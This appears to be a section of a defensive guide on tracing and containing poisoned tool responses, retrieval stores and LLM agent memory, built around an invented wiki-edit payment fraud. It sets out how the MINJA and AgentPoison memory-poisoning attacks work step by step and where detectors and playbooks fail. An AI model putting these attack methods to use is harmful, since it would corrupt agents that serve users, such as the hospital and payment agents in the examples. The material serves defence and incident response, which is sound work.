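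Value matching and replay can show which exposed decisions the artifact influenced. Even if these tests find nothing for a call, the call may have copied the false number into a file without using it, and a later session may have relied on that file. It is safer to trace everything the call wrote, unless a comparison with the clean version shows that the poison didn't change those outputs.

### Three classes of decision

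| Class | When a decision belongs in it |
| --- | --- |
| Influence shown | The call was exposed, and there is good evidence that the artifact influenced the decision |
| Exposed without shown influence | The call was exposed, or may have been, and there is no such evidence |
| Not exposed | A complete context record contains nothing in the set |

A call with no context record can't go in the last class. It belongs in the middle class if it could have read something in the set, so poor logging makes the middle class larger. Entries may be missing because of cost or privacy, and *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) adds that developers may not have anticipated which function calls an investigation would need.

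Times and permissions can rule out some of these calls. A session that ended before the attacker edited the page couldn't have read the false number, and neither could one without access to the wiki or to anything derived from it. Analysing the application's source code might also show that a session had no way to read a particular store. Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that does a similar analysis to find where malicious content entered, and it identified the right function call in all eight of their test incidents. But Origin covers only applications whose code fixes the order of steps, and many agents choose their next step as they go.

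High-impact decisions in the middle category need review even though nothing links them to the artifact. Replay can easily miss an effect that occurs in only a few runs, and a missing record may hide a direct match. Checking one bank account takes minutes, and a wrong one could cost thousands. It makes sense to review payments, deletions, permission changes and messages sent outside the company, and to skip most of the rest.

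Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, automate something similar for outdated memories. When new evidence replaces a memory, their system follows the recorded dependencies and marks the claims that relied on the old one as needing verification. It keeps the old text, which an investigator would also need as evidence. But their benchmark supplied the dependencies, so it doesn't show whether a system could work them out from ordinary memory text.

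### A worked case

This invented case reuses the account numbers from earlier. The supplier's real account ends in 4471, as version 11 of its wiki page states. At 10:05 on Monday 9 March, someone changes the number on the page to 9920, creating version 12. At noon, a connector copies version 12 into a retrieval store as passage P. Someone restores the correct number at 17:40, creating version 13, and the connector replaces P at midnight.

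The investigator starts work on 19 March with the log below. It lists only calls that changed something, and it omits the users' requests and the invoices, none of which contained an account number.

| Call | Time | Outside content in the context | What the call did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 9 March, 09:40 | Wiki page, version 11 | Paid €1,200 to 4471 |
| B1 | 9 March, 11:15 | Wiki page, version 12 | Paid €2,400 to 9920 |
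| B2 | 9 March, 11:16 | Version 12 and the payment confirmation | Saved note N, which gives the account as 9920 |
| C1 | 9 March, 14:30 | Passage P | Added the supplier's Thursday delivery to the calendar (entry K) |
| D1 | 10 March, 10:00 | Wiki page, version 13 | Paid €900 to 4471 |
| E1 | 11 March, 09:00 | Calendar entry K | Moved a team meeting (entry L) |
| F1 | 16 March, 09:30 | Note N | Paid €3,100 to 9920 |
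| F2 | 16 March, 09:32 | Note N and the payment confirmation | Emailed the account number to the accounts team's agent (message M) |
| G1 | 17 March, 15:00 | Message M | Changed the supplier's account to 9920 in the accounting system (record R) |
| H1 | 18 March, 11:00 | Not recorded | Scheduled a €6,500 payment for 25 March (entry S), with no account number in the log |

The letter in each call's name identifies its session. The trace takes four rounds:

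| Round | Items to search for | Newly exposed calls | New items they wrote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Version 12, P | B1, B2, C1 | N, K |
| 2 | N, K | E1, F1, F2 and possibly H1 | L, M, S |
| 3 | L, M, S | G1 | R |
| 4 | R | None | None |

(The payments also left records at the bank. The table omits them because the only logged calls that received one, B2 and F2, were exposed anyway.)

H1 first appears in round 2. By 18 March, a new session could no longer fetch version 12 or passage P, but it could still read note N. The log doesn't show what H1 received, so the investigator has to assume it may have read the note.

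| Call | Decision | Evidence | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Pay €1,200 to 4471 | The context contained only version 11 | Not exposed |
| B1 | Pay €2,400 to 9920 | Only version 12 contained 9920 | Influence shown |
| B2 | Save note N | The note repeats 9920 | Influence shown |
| C1 | Add the delivery | Versions 11 and 12 give the same delivery day | Exposed without shown influence |
| D1 | Pay €900 to 4471 | The context contained only version 13 | Not exposed |
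| E1 | Move the meeting | Entry K contains no account number | Exposed without shown influence |
| F1 | Pay €3,100 to 9920 | Only note N contained 9920 | Influence shown |
| F2 | Email the account number | The message repeats 9920 | Influence shown |
| G1 | Change the supplier's account | Only message M contained 9920 | Influence shown |
| H1 | Schedule €6,500 | Note N was available, and the context is unknown | Exposed without shown influence |

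Five decisions show influence, three show none but were or may have been exposed, and two were not exposed. The thief has received €5,500. An investigator who checked only the sessions that opened the wiki page would have found the first €2,400 but missed the other €3,100 and the changed accounting record, which could send future payments to the thief.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, measures this problem by separately counting the sessions that retrieve the original poisoned entry, only derived copies, or both. In the invented case, sessions E, F and G received only derived items, so searching for the page and its copy would miss three of the five sessions known to be exposed.

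H1 is the most urgent record to check, even though it is in the middle class, because it involves the largest payment and there are still six days to stop it. If the accounting system shows that the money will go to 9920, the investigator can cancel the payment and will have good evidence of influence. If it shows 4471, the payment can go ahead.

Searching the logs for 9920 would have found the same five influenced decisions in less time. But if note N had instead told the agent to pay this supplier the same way as on 9 March, the search would have missed the note, while the full trace would still have found it.

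The trace depends on having every link, because one missing link can hide everything that came after it. If the log hadn't recorded that B2 saved note N, the investigator would have missed sessions F and G. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by randomly deleting links from the records their repair system used. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use after the repair, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did.

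### Earlier work on operating systems

Security researchers developed this kind of tracing for ordinary computers well before language-model agents existed. SLEUTH (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) builds a graph from an operating system's audit log that connects processes to the files and network connections they used. It traces backward from an alarm to the attacker's entry point, then forward to find the damage.

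SLEUTH also gives each item a trust label, which by default spreads from inputs to outputs, much as in information-flow control. This can mark too much as suspect but shouldn't miss part of an attack. Following every link forward produced graphs with millions of connections. SLEUTH made them 100 to 500 times smaller by giving each connection a length, short for those likely to be part of the attack and long for those leading to trusted items, and dropping whatever was too far from the starting point. In a test organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, it reduced one log of 38.5 million events to a graph of 130.

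*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that also repairs the damage. Retro is designed to undo the attacker's action by restoring the affected files from an earlier checkpoint, then rerun the legitimate actions that depended on those files. Taser, an earlier system, could wrongly roll back hundreds or thousands of files because it treated everything connected to the attack as damaged.

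Retro avoids this by checking whether the change matters to each later action. Suppose an attacker adds an account to the password file, and a user called Alice later logs in. Her login reads the file but uses only her own entry, which the attacker didn't change, so Retro doesn't need to rerun the login. Of ten test scenarios, six needed no help from the user, two needed the user's confirmation, and two needed some manual work. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) later extended the approach to attacks that spread between machines.

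### What changes with a language model

Investigators can use the same basic method for agents, following reads and writes outward from the source, but they still need logs from before the attack. Once Retro has deleted the relevant logs, it can't repair an intrusion, and an agent's operator has the same problem once the context records are gone.

Retro's check on inputs is much harder to apply to a model. In the worked case, C1 needed only the delivery day, which the attacker hadn't changed. But the model received the whole passage, and it's impossible to tell from any log that it used only that line. SLEUTH also keeps separate trust labels for a process's code and its data, which a model's single stream of tokens doesn't allow. Its distance limit could be misleading, because G1 is three steps from the wiki page and copied the false number as accurately as B1 did.

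Rerunning the work is also less reliable. Retro stops rerunning a process once the process behaves as it did originally, but a model may word a note differently or choose another tool even when its input hasn't changed. *MemShift* (2026), a study of memories derived from other records, notes that software build systems can safely rebuild whatever depends on a changed file because the rebuild is deterministic. After an incident, correcting the affected records directly is therefore often safer than having the agent repeat a week's work.

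### Rollback and recovery for agents

Many agent frameworks can return an agent to a saved checkpoint, but this doesn't undo what the agent did outside its own software. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that detected duplicate payments by their reference numbers. After each restore, the agent created a new reference number, so the bank treated the repeated request as a new payment. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten trials without a restore. The test used one model and simulated services, but the researchers also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar side effects across 12 agent frameworks.

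If the operator in the worked case restored session B to a point before the agent opened the poisoned page, the agent might pay the €2,400 invoice again. The supplier does need a second payment, but any other order or email from the session would go out twice. Note N would remain unless the operator restored the notes too. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, which would undo a note stored in that environment but not a payment already made.

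Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate log of irreversible actions. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call was equivalent to an earlier one, the agent would receive the recorded response instead of repeating the action. If it differed in an important way, such as having a different recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly approved a new branch. They haven't yet implemented this, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or an attacker could fool it.

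The investigator also needs to know which of the affected actions can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes reversible actions, compensatable actions, whose effects a further action can counterbalance, and irreversible ones. In the worked case:

- Note N and accounting record R are reversible, because the investigator can correct them.
- Message M is compensatable. The investigator can send a correction but can't stop the accounts team's agent from having read the original.
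- The payments of €2,400 and €3,100 are irreversible from the agent's side, although the bank may be able to recover some of the money.

A log entry for a request doesn't always show what happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, distinguishes between whether the agent sent a request, whether the outside service committed the change, and whether the intended result was achieved. For B1, the agent sent the request and the bank moved the money, but the supplier's invoice is still unpaid. The investigator needs the bank's record and the supplier's confirmation, as well as the log, to establish all three.

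Developers can make recovery easier by planning for it when they build a tool. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool saves what it will need to reverse an action before carrying it out, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. CoAgent marks payments and external email as unrecoverable. It is designed for conflicts between agents working at the same time, and it discards the saved material when the session commits its changes. An investigator who arrived ten days later could use that material only if the operator had kept it past the commit.

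Recovery remains much less developed than tracing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared several recovery systems from 2026 and found that all of them still require someone to reconcile actions that have already reached outside services.

Memory repair is more promising because the operator controls the data. Zhao and colleagues' system first withdraws every affected item, then rebuilds what it can from sound sources and returns only the items that pass its checks. Six existing memory systems without this kind of repair left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items available to the agent. The new system left none, but it withdraws everything the trace reaches, so that result follows from its design when the links are complete. The rebuilding results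 are more informative. On the tool-use benchmark, the system restored 22.4% to 45.1% of the items it classified as potentially repairable, depending on whether the source had been deleted, corrected or replaced by a new interface.

When affected content has reached another organisation's agent, the operator may be unable to correct it because, as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out, the sender may have no authority to change the recipient's records. The survey suggests that a repair process should separately track whether the recipient was notified, whether they confirmed marking the content invalid, and whether anyone verified that it no longer affects their agent. If the accounts team in the worked case belonged to an outside firm, the investigator could report the false number but would need the firm's help to find every payment that used it.

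## Containing tool-response poisoning and memory poisoning

Responders have to start containing the false account number before they finish tracing how far it spread, because the agent may be about to make another payment. If the number is only in the context of a running session, ending the session removes it. If the agent has saved it to memory, any later session can read it, so responders have to delete it from memory too.

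### Order of work for a poisoned tool response

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the context records, the source as it stands now, the retrieval store and the agent's memory.
2. Suspend the tools and credentials that can do harm, such as those for payments, outgoing email and deletion.
3. Block the source so that no agent can fetch it.
4. Clear cached copies.
5. End every session whose history still contains the text.
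6. Check what those sessions wrote.
7. Reverse their harmful actions, or compensate for them where reversal is impossible.
8. Restore access in stages.

Copying the records comes first because steps 4 and 5 can destroy evidence. A cached page, for example, may be the only surviving copy of what the agent read. If money is about to move, responders should suspend the payment tool before copying the records, since suspending it destroys no evidence.

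Step 2 covers credentials because turning off a tool in one agent doesn't cancel the access token behind it, which a script or another agent may still use. If the attacker has added a credential of their own, like the SSH key registered through the poisoned release page, responders have to revoke it separately. Read-only tools can often stay on, but a tool that fetches web pages can also send data out in the address it requests, as happened in ShadowLeak.

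How to block the source depends on who controls it. A company can restore its own wiki page and lock it against edits, but can only block the address of an outside website. Cached copies may remain after either step. In the invented case from the forward trace, someone corrected the wiki at 17:40, but the retrieval store kept the false number until midnight.

The forward trace in step 6 determines what step 7 has to undo. If the trace finds that a session saved the text to memory, the memory needs its own clean-up.

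For step 8, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a phased return with closer monitoring. The office agent could get its read-only tools back first and its payment tool last, with a person confirming any bank details for the first few weeks. Before the agent returns to service, responders can run the original request against the corrected wiki in a test environment and check that the agent chooses the account ending in 4471.

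### Why blocking the source isn't enough

Blocking the wiki page only prevents new fetches. Suppose the session that paid €2,400 to the thief was still open at 18:00, after someone had corrected the page, and the user asked the agent to pay another invoice from the same supplier. The agent already had an account number in its context and no reason to reopen the wiki, so it would probably have paid 9920 again. Even if it had opened the corrected page, its context would have contained both numbers and a confirmation that the payment to the wrong one had gone through.

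Starting a new session from the user's original request and files that someone has checked is safer than deleting the page from the conversation's history, though it may be more disruptive. The number also appears in the agent's own payment request, and perhaps in a compaction summary, so responders would have to find every copy and every decision based on it. The contaminated agent shouldn't write the handover note, because it could copy the false number into it.

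Responders should also look for inactive conversations. If a user can reopen last week's conversation with its full history, the text in it can still affect the agent. The same is true of a sub-agent waiting for its next task.

### How attackers poison memory

A poisoned tool response can lead to poisoned memory if the agent saves what it read. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, the agent later writes an expense summary but names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The user receives the summary they asked for and may not notice the change.

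Two other attacks, MINJA and AgentPoison, reach memory by different routes. The Coalition for Secure AI has a playbook for each.

#### MINJA

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory just by asking it questions. The attack, called MINJA, targets agents that save past questions with their reasoning and reuse the most similar ones as examples. It also requires all users to share one memory. Against a hospital's records agent, it works like this:

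1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false claim that A's records are now stored under patient B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, looks up B, and saves the question with its reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less of the added text each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and keeps making the same substitution.
4. A doctor later asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the saved records and returns B's data.

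By the end, the attacker's questions look normal, and the false link appears only in the agent's own saved reasoning.

The researchers tested agents for medical records, shopping and general questions, all running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the later test questions led the agent to repeat the false reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients in the MIMIC-III hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. It measures false reasoning in the agent's response, not how often a wrong purchase or prescription would follow.

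The agents' memories were nearly empty at the start. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent that already had six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient:

| Model | Attack success with empty memory | Attack success with six legitimate entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
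| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

The drop is large, but the test used a single pair of patients from MIMIC-III, the database on which MINJA did worst in the original study. In that study, when Dong, Xu and colleagues mixed 100 harmless questions in with the attack instead of 25, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and in the shopping test.

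*MemoryDojo* found a similar effect when it filled agents' memories with long, harmless conversation histories before the attack. Poisoning became less effective on every memory system tested. But four of the systems still stored more than 95% of the planted entries, so the attack weakened mainly because other memories competed with those entries for retrieval. A full memory may therefore hide an attack while the planted entries remain stored.

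#### AgentPoison

The attack in *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) needs more access. The attacker has to write a few entries directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base, and uses the internals of an embedding model to design them. Each entry pairs a question containing a trigger phrase with an example of a harmful action.

The attacker searches for a phrase that moves any question containing it into the same region of the vector space, far from normal questions. When a user's request contains the phrase, the store returns the poisoned examples; otherwise, the agent behaves almost normally.

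Across agents for driving, question answering and medical records, the store returned poisoned entries for 82% of requests with the trigger, and the attack had its intended final effect 63% of the time. Performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%. The 63% figure is more relevant to an investigator than the average attack success rate above 80% cited in the paper's abstract, because it measures the outcome. Triggers designed for one embedding model often worked on others, so the attacker may not need access to the internals of the victim's own model. The attacker does need a way to get the trigger phrase into a user's request, which MINJA doesn't require.

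MINJA's records trace back to a user account that asked a series of similar questions, while AgentPoison's trace back to whoever could write to the store. Newer attacks may not leave either trace. *MemPoison* (2026), which compares its attack with both, normally plants a single entry in one turn of conversation.

### Responding to poisoned memory

1. Suspend reads of the affected entries, and stop new writes by the route the attacker used.
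2. Find and date the first bad write.
3. Remove the bad entries, or roll the memory back to an earlier state.
4. Rebuild any summaries and embeddings derived from them.
5. Review the decisions the agent has made since the first bad write.

Suspending reads stops the harm while keeping the entries as evidence. If the software can't hide individual entries, responders can temporarily turn off all memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) studies local agents that keep their memory in files. If such an agent loads a whole file at the start of each session, responders have to replace the file with a clean version. With a hosted chatbot, the provider manages the memory, so the customer may depend on the provider to suspend entries or supply their history.

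Stopping new writes matters because an attacker can poison the memory again. Dong, Xu and colleagues point out that letting old memories fade is a weak defence against MINJA, because the attacker can plant new records just before the victim asks a question.

The entry that caused the harm may not be the first bad one. In a MINJA attack, the record that misled the doctor may contain a normal question, while the first records still contain the attacker's full false claim. An investigator who finds a record like this should look further back for others from the same account about the same patient. The write log is better evidence than an entry's displayed date, because the agent may have overwritten an old, harmless entry with a bad one.

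Step 4 is needed because deleting a note doesn't change a summary written from it. If an agent summarised ten notes and one contained 9920, responders have to rewrite the summary from the other nine and compute a new vector for it. They should then test whether the agent can recall its legitimate memories, because *MemoryDojo* found that poisoning reduced recall of harmless conversations in three memory systems, A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0.

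In step 5, the investigator can sort decisions into the three classes from the forward trace. In the invented case, the review period starts at 11:16 on 9 March, when the agent saved the note containing 9920. The earlier €2,400 payment belongs to the tool-response part of the incident.

As a final check, it is better to query the memory store directly for the affected subjects, and for the trigger if the investigator knows it, than to ask the agent a few normal questions. Those questions can miss the poisoning because an agent poisoned with AgentPoison behaves normally until the trigger appears, and in other cases the agent may not search its memory during the test.

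### Selective deletion or full rollback

Selective deletion keeps the agent's legitimate memories but relies on responders finding every bad one. A full rollback restores the memory as it was before the first bad write. This also removes bad entries nobody has found, but it loses everything legitimate that the agent saved afterwards.

Poisoned entries can be hard to find. Dong, Xu and colleagues found that MINJA's malicious records were so mixed with benign ones in vector space that a similarity filter couldn't separate them. AgentPoison's entries may be easier to find this way because the attack is designed to place them in a separate region.

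General-purpose detectors also do poorly. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, four of them caught between 0.4% and 36.2% of stored injections when the text reappeared in a later session.

Knowing what the attack looked like can help a great deal. Dong, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag their attack queries, first with a prompt describing the swap of one patient's data for another's, then with a prompt about any potential risk:

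| Agent | Caught by the specific prompt | Caught by the general prompt | Harmless queries flagged by the general prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical records, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Medical records, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| General questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific prompt worked well for the medical agent and failed completely elsewhere. That would be a serious weakness in a permanent filter, but an investigator already has an example of the attack and can write a prompt to match it. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes a more systematic post-incident audit that combines a measure of each memory's causal effect with a search for structural anomalies.

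Sunil and colleagues tried giving each memory a trust score and filtering out those with low scores. The threshold was hard to set because a strict one could reject every entry, while a loose one missed subtle attacks.

A rough calculation can help responders choose between selective deletion and rollback. Suppose an agent has saved 400 notes since the first bad write, and 20 of them are bad. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, described earlier, losing 1% of the recorded links left 17.7% of the affected items in use. If selective deletion missed the same share here, about 3.5 bad notes would remain on average. If each would cost €500, the expected loss is about €1,770. A rollback would lose the 380 good notes, which would cost €760 to replace at €2 each, so rollback is cheaper. If a missed note would cost only €100, the expected loss falls to about €350 and selective deletion is cheaper.

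Rollback has risks. If the investigator dates the first bad write too late, the restored copy will contain the poison. An old copy may also bring back personal data that a user has since asked the company to erase, or mistakes that someone has corrected.

Wiping the entire memory avoids the dating problem, but in the test by Sunil and colleagues, MINJA worked best against an empty memory. A wipe could therefore make the next attack easier if the attacker can still reach the agent.

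When an agent's memory is valuable, it is often best to combine rollback with quarantine. Responders restore the earlier state, quarantine everything the agent saved afterwards, and return entries once someone has checked them. Checking 400 notes at a minute each would take nearly seven hours, so it makes sense to start with the ones people use most.

### Where a poisoned retrieval store fits

Like a tool response, the text in a retrieval store usually comes from an outside source that someone else may control. It also stays available after a session ends, as memory does, and one bad passage may reach every user allowed to search the store.

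| | Poisoned tool response | Poisoned retrieval store | Poisoned memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the content sits | The outside source, caches and the context of open sessions | The source document and its indexed passages | Entries the agent saved, and summaries made from them |
| How long it acts | Until the session ends, or longer if another session fetches it | As long as searches return the passage | In any later session that loads or retrieves it |
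| Who can delete it | The source's owner, while the agent's operator clears caches and sessions | The document's owner and the store's operator | The agent's operator, the user or the service provider, depending on the product |
| What responders quarantine | The source, dangerous tools and exposed sessions | The document, its passages and exposed sessions | The affected entries, everything derived from them and exposed sessions |
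| What rollback means | Starting from a clean context and reversing outside actions | Restoring a clean document and index | Restoring an earlier memory state and rebuilding what came from the bad entries |
| When the incident is closed | No agent can fetch the text, no session can use it, and someone has dealt with its writes and actions | The same, and neither the index nor the next synchronisation can bring it back | No session can read the entries or their derivatives, and someone has reviewed the decisions made since the first bad write |

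Responders have to clean both the document and the index. Correcting only the document leaves the old passages in the index for a while, as in the invented case, and removing only the passages lets the next synchronisation add them again. Neither step affects a conversation that has already received a bad passage, so responders have to end exposed sessions here too.

One incident can need all three responses. In the invented case, the false number appeared on a wiki page, in an indexed passage and in a saved note.

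### What the CoSAI playbooks cover

The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) includes four sample playbooks relevant to these incidents. Only the one for prompt injection branches by entry route:

- If the injection came from user input, responders suspend the session and a person reviews its prompts.
- If it came from web content, they validate the retrieved document more strictly, lower its rank or remove content from it.
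- If it was in the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline and start a security review.

Each branch then alerts the security team, logs the incident and ends.

The web branch is the closest match for a poisoned tool response, but it omits most containment steps. It doesn't end the session, suspend any tools, check what the agent wrote or reverse its actions. In the invoice run, it could remove the wiki page from future results but leave the payment tool enabled and the false account number in the agent's notes. The playbook probably wouldn't start in that case, because it scans for known injection templates and a false account number doesn't match one.

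The other three playbooks follow a similar pattern:

| Playbook | What it monitors | What it quarantines | How it cleans up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MINJA | Unusual reasoning in new memories | The affected part of memory and the current session | Deletes or relabels records, and retrains or resets the agent if its planning was affected |
| Poison-RAG | Suspicious new tags on items | The item, by removing it from the search index | Corrects the tags, regenerates embeddings and rebuilds the index |
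| AgentPoison | Unusual memories and retrieval patterns | The suspicious memories or knowledge-base entries | Purges records, updates the index and resets the agent if necessary |

The MINJA playbook isolates the current session, but other sessions may have read the same poisoned record. It also describes the attack as indirect prompt injection, although a MINJA attacker enters the queries directly. A responder who took that label literally might search for a poisoned document while the attacker's account stayed active. The playbook does send analysts the suspected chain of attacker queries, which should lead them to the account.

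Poison-RAG is an attack on recommender systems that changes the tags on items to raise or lower their ranking. The playbook for responding to it is the only one with an explicit step for regenerating embeddings. But the playbook covers only a review of tags, which would miss a false account number in the body of a correctly tagged document.

None of the four playbooks includes steps for dating the first bad write, reviewing the agent's earlier decisions or restoring access. Some of the missing measures appear in the framework's general guidance, which lists disabling an agent's tools, purging conversation history, preserving the state of the vector database and restoring service in phases. A team that follows only the playbooks could overlook them.

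The most useful change would be to add a check for memory writes after the web branch. If the agent had saved anything, the playbook could start the clean-up from the MINJA playbook. The format the coalition uses already allows one playbook to call another, so this wouldn't require a new design.

### Automatic memory and compaction

One could object that containing tool-response poisoning and memory poisoning separately makes little sense for agents that save memories automatically. Anything such an agent reads may enter memory within seconds, and compaction can preserve a false claim after the original page has left the context. Every poisoned tool response might then also be a case of memory poisoning.

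There is good evidence that agents often save malicious content. *Hidden in Memory* reports that its attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for each model's success rate is about 80% to 99%, which is high even at the lower end.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, by Xie, Zhu and colleagues, is more informative because it measures each stage separately. They built 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. In each, an agent received malicious content in one session and had a chance to store it in memory, a file or a connected application. The researchers then ended the session, discarded its conversation history and gave a new session a normal request. They measured three rates:

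- the write rate, *W* = writes / attempts
- the incorporation rate, *I* = times a later session received the stored content / writes
- the activation rate, *A* = times the content had the attacker's intended effect / times a later session received it

The overall success rate is *W* × *I* × *A*. Averaged over five models, the write rate was 77.4%, the incorporation rate 86.3% and the activation rate 64.6%. The average overall success rate was 41.9%. (This isn't exactly the product of the three averages, because the rates vary together across models and settings.)

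About 23% of attempts therefore stored nothing, and ending the session was enough to contain them. Storage rates varied widely by model. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 stored the content 37.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 97.5%. These attacks were all designed to persist, so rates may be lower for ordinary poisoned pages.

The distinction therefore still holds, but responders can't assume that an incident stayed within one session. A write rate of 77.4% is a strong reason to check for memory writes every time, especially if the agent saves memories without asking. False facts, such as a wrong account number, also succeeded most often in later sessions, at 73.6%, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences.

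Where the agent stored the content also mattered. When the software loaded it into every session by default, the later session always received it. When the agent had to search for it, the later session received it only about half the time, usually because the agent never ran the search. A clean result from one new session is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean. (Yao and colleagues took the cases for their cross-session test from this study.)

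The researchers didn't test compaction, because they discarded the conversation history between sessions. A compaction summary usually belongs to one conversation, so permanently ending that conversation removes it. But if the software saves the summary and loads it into new conversations, responders should treat it as memory. The same applies to any stored text that a new session could read after every current session had ended, whatever the product calls it.
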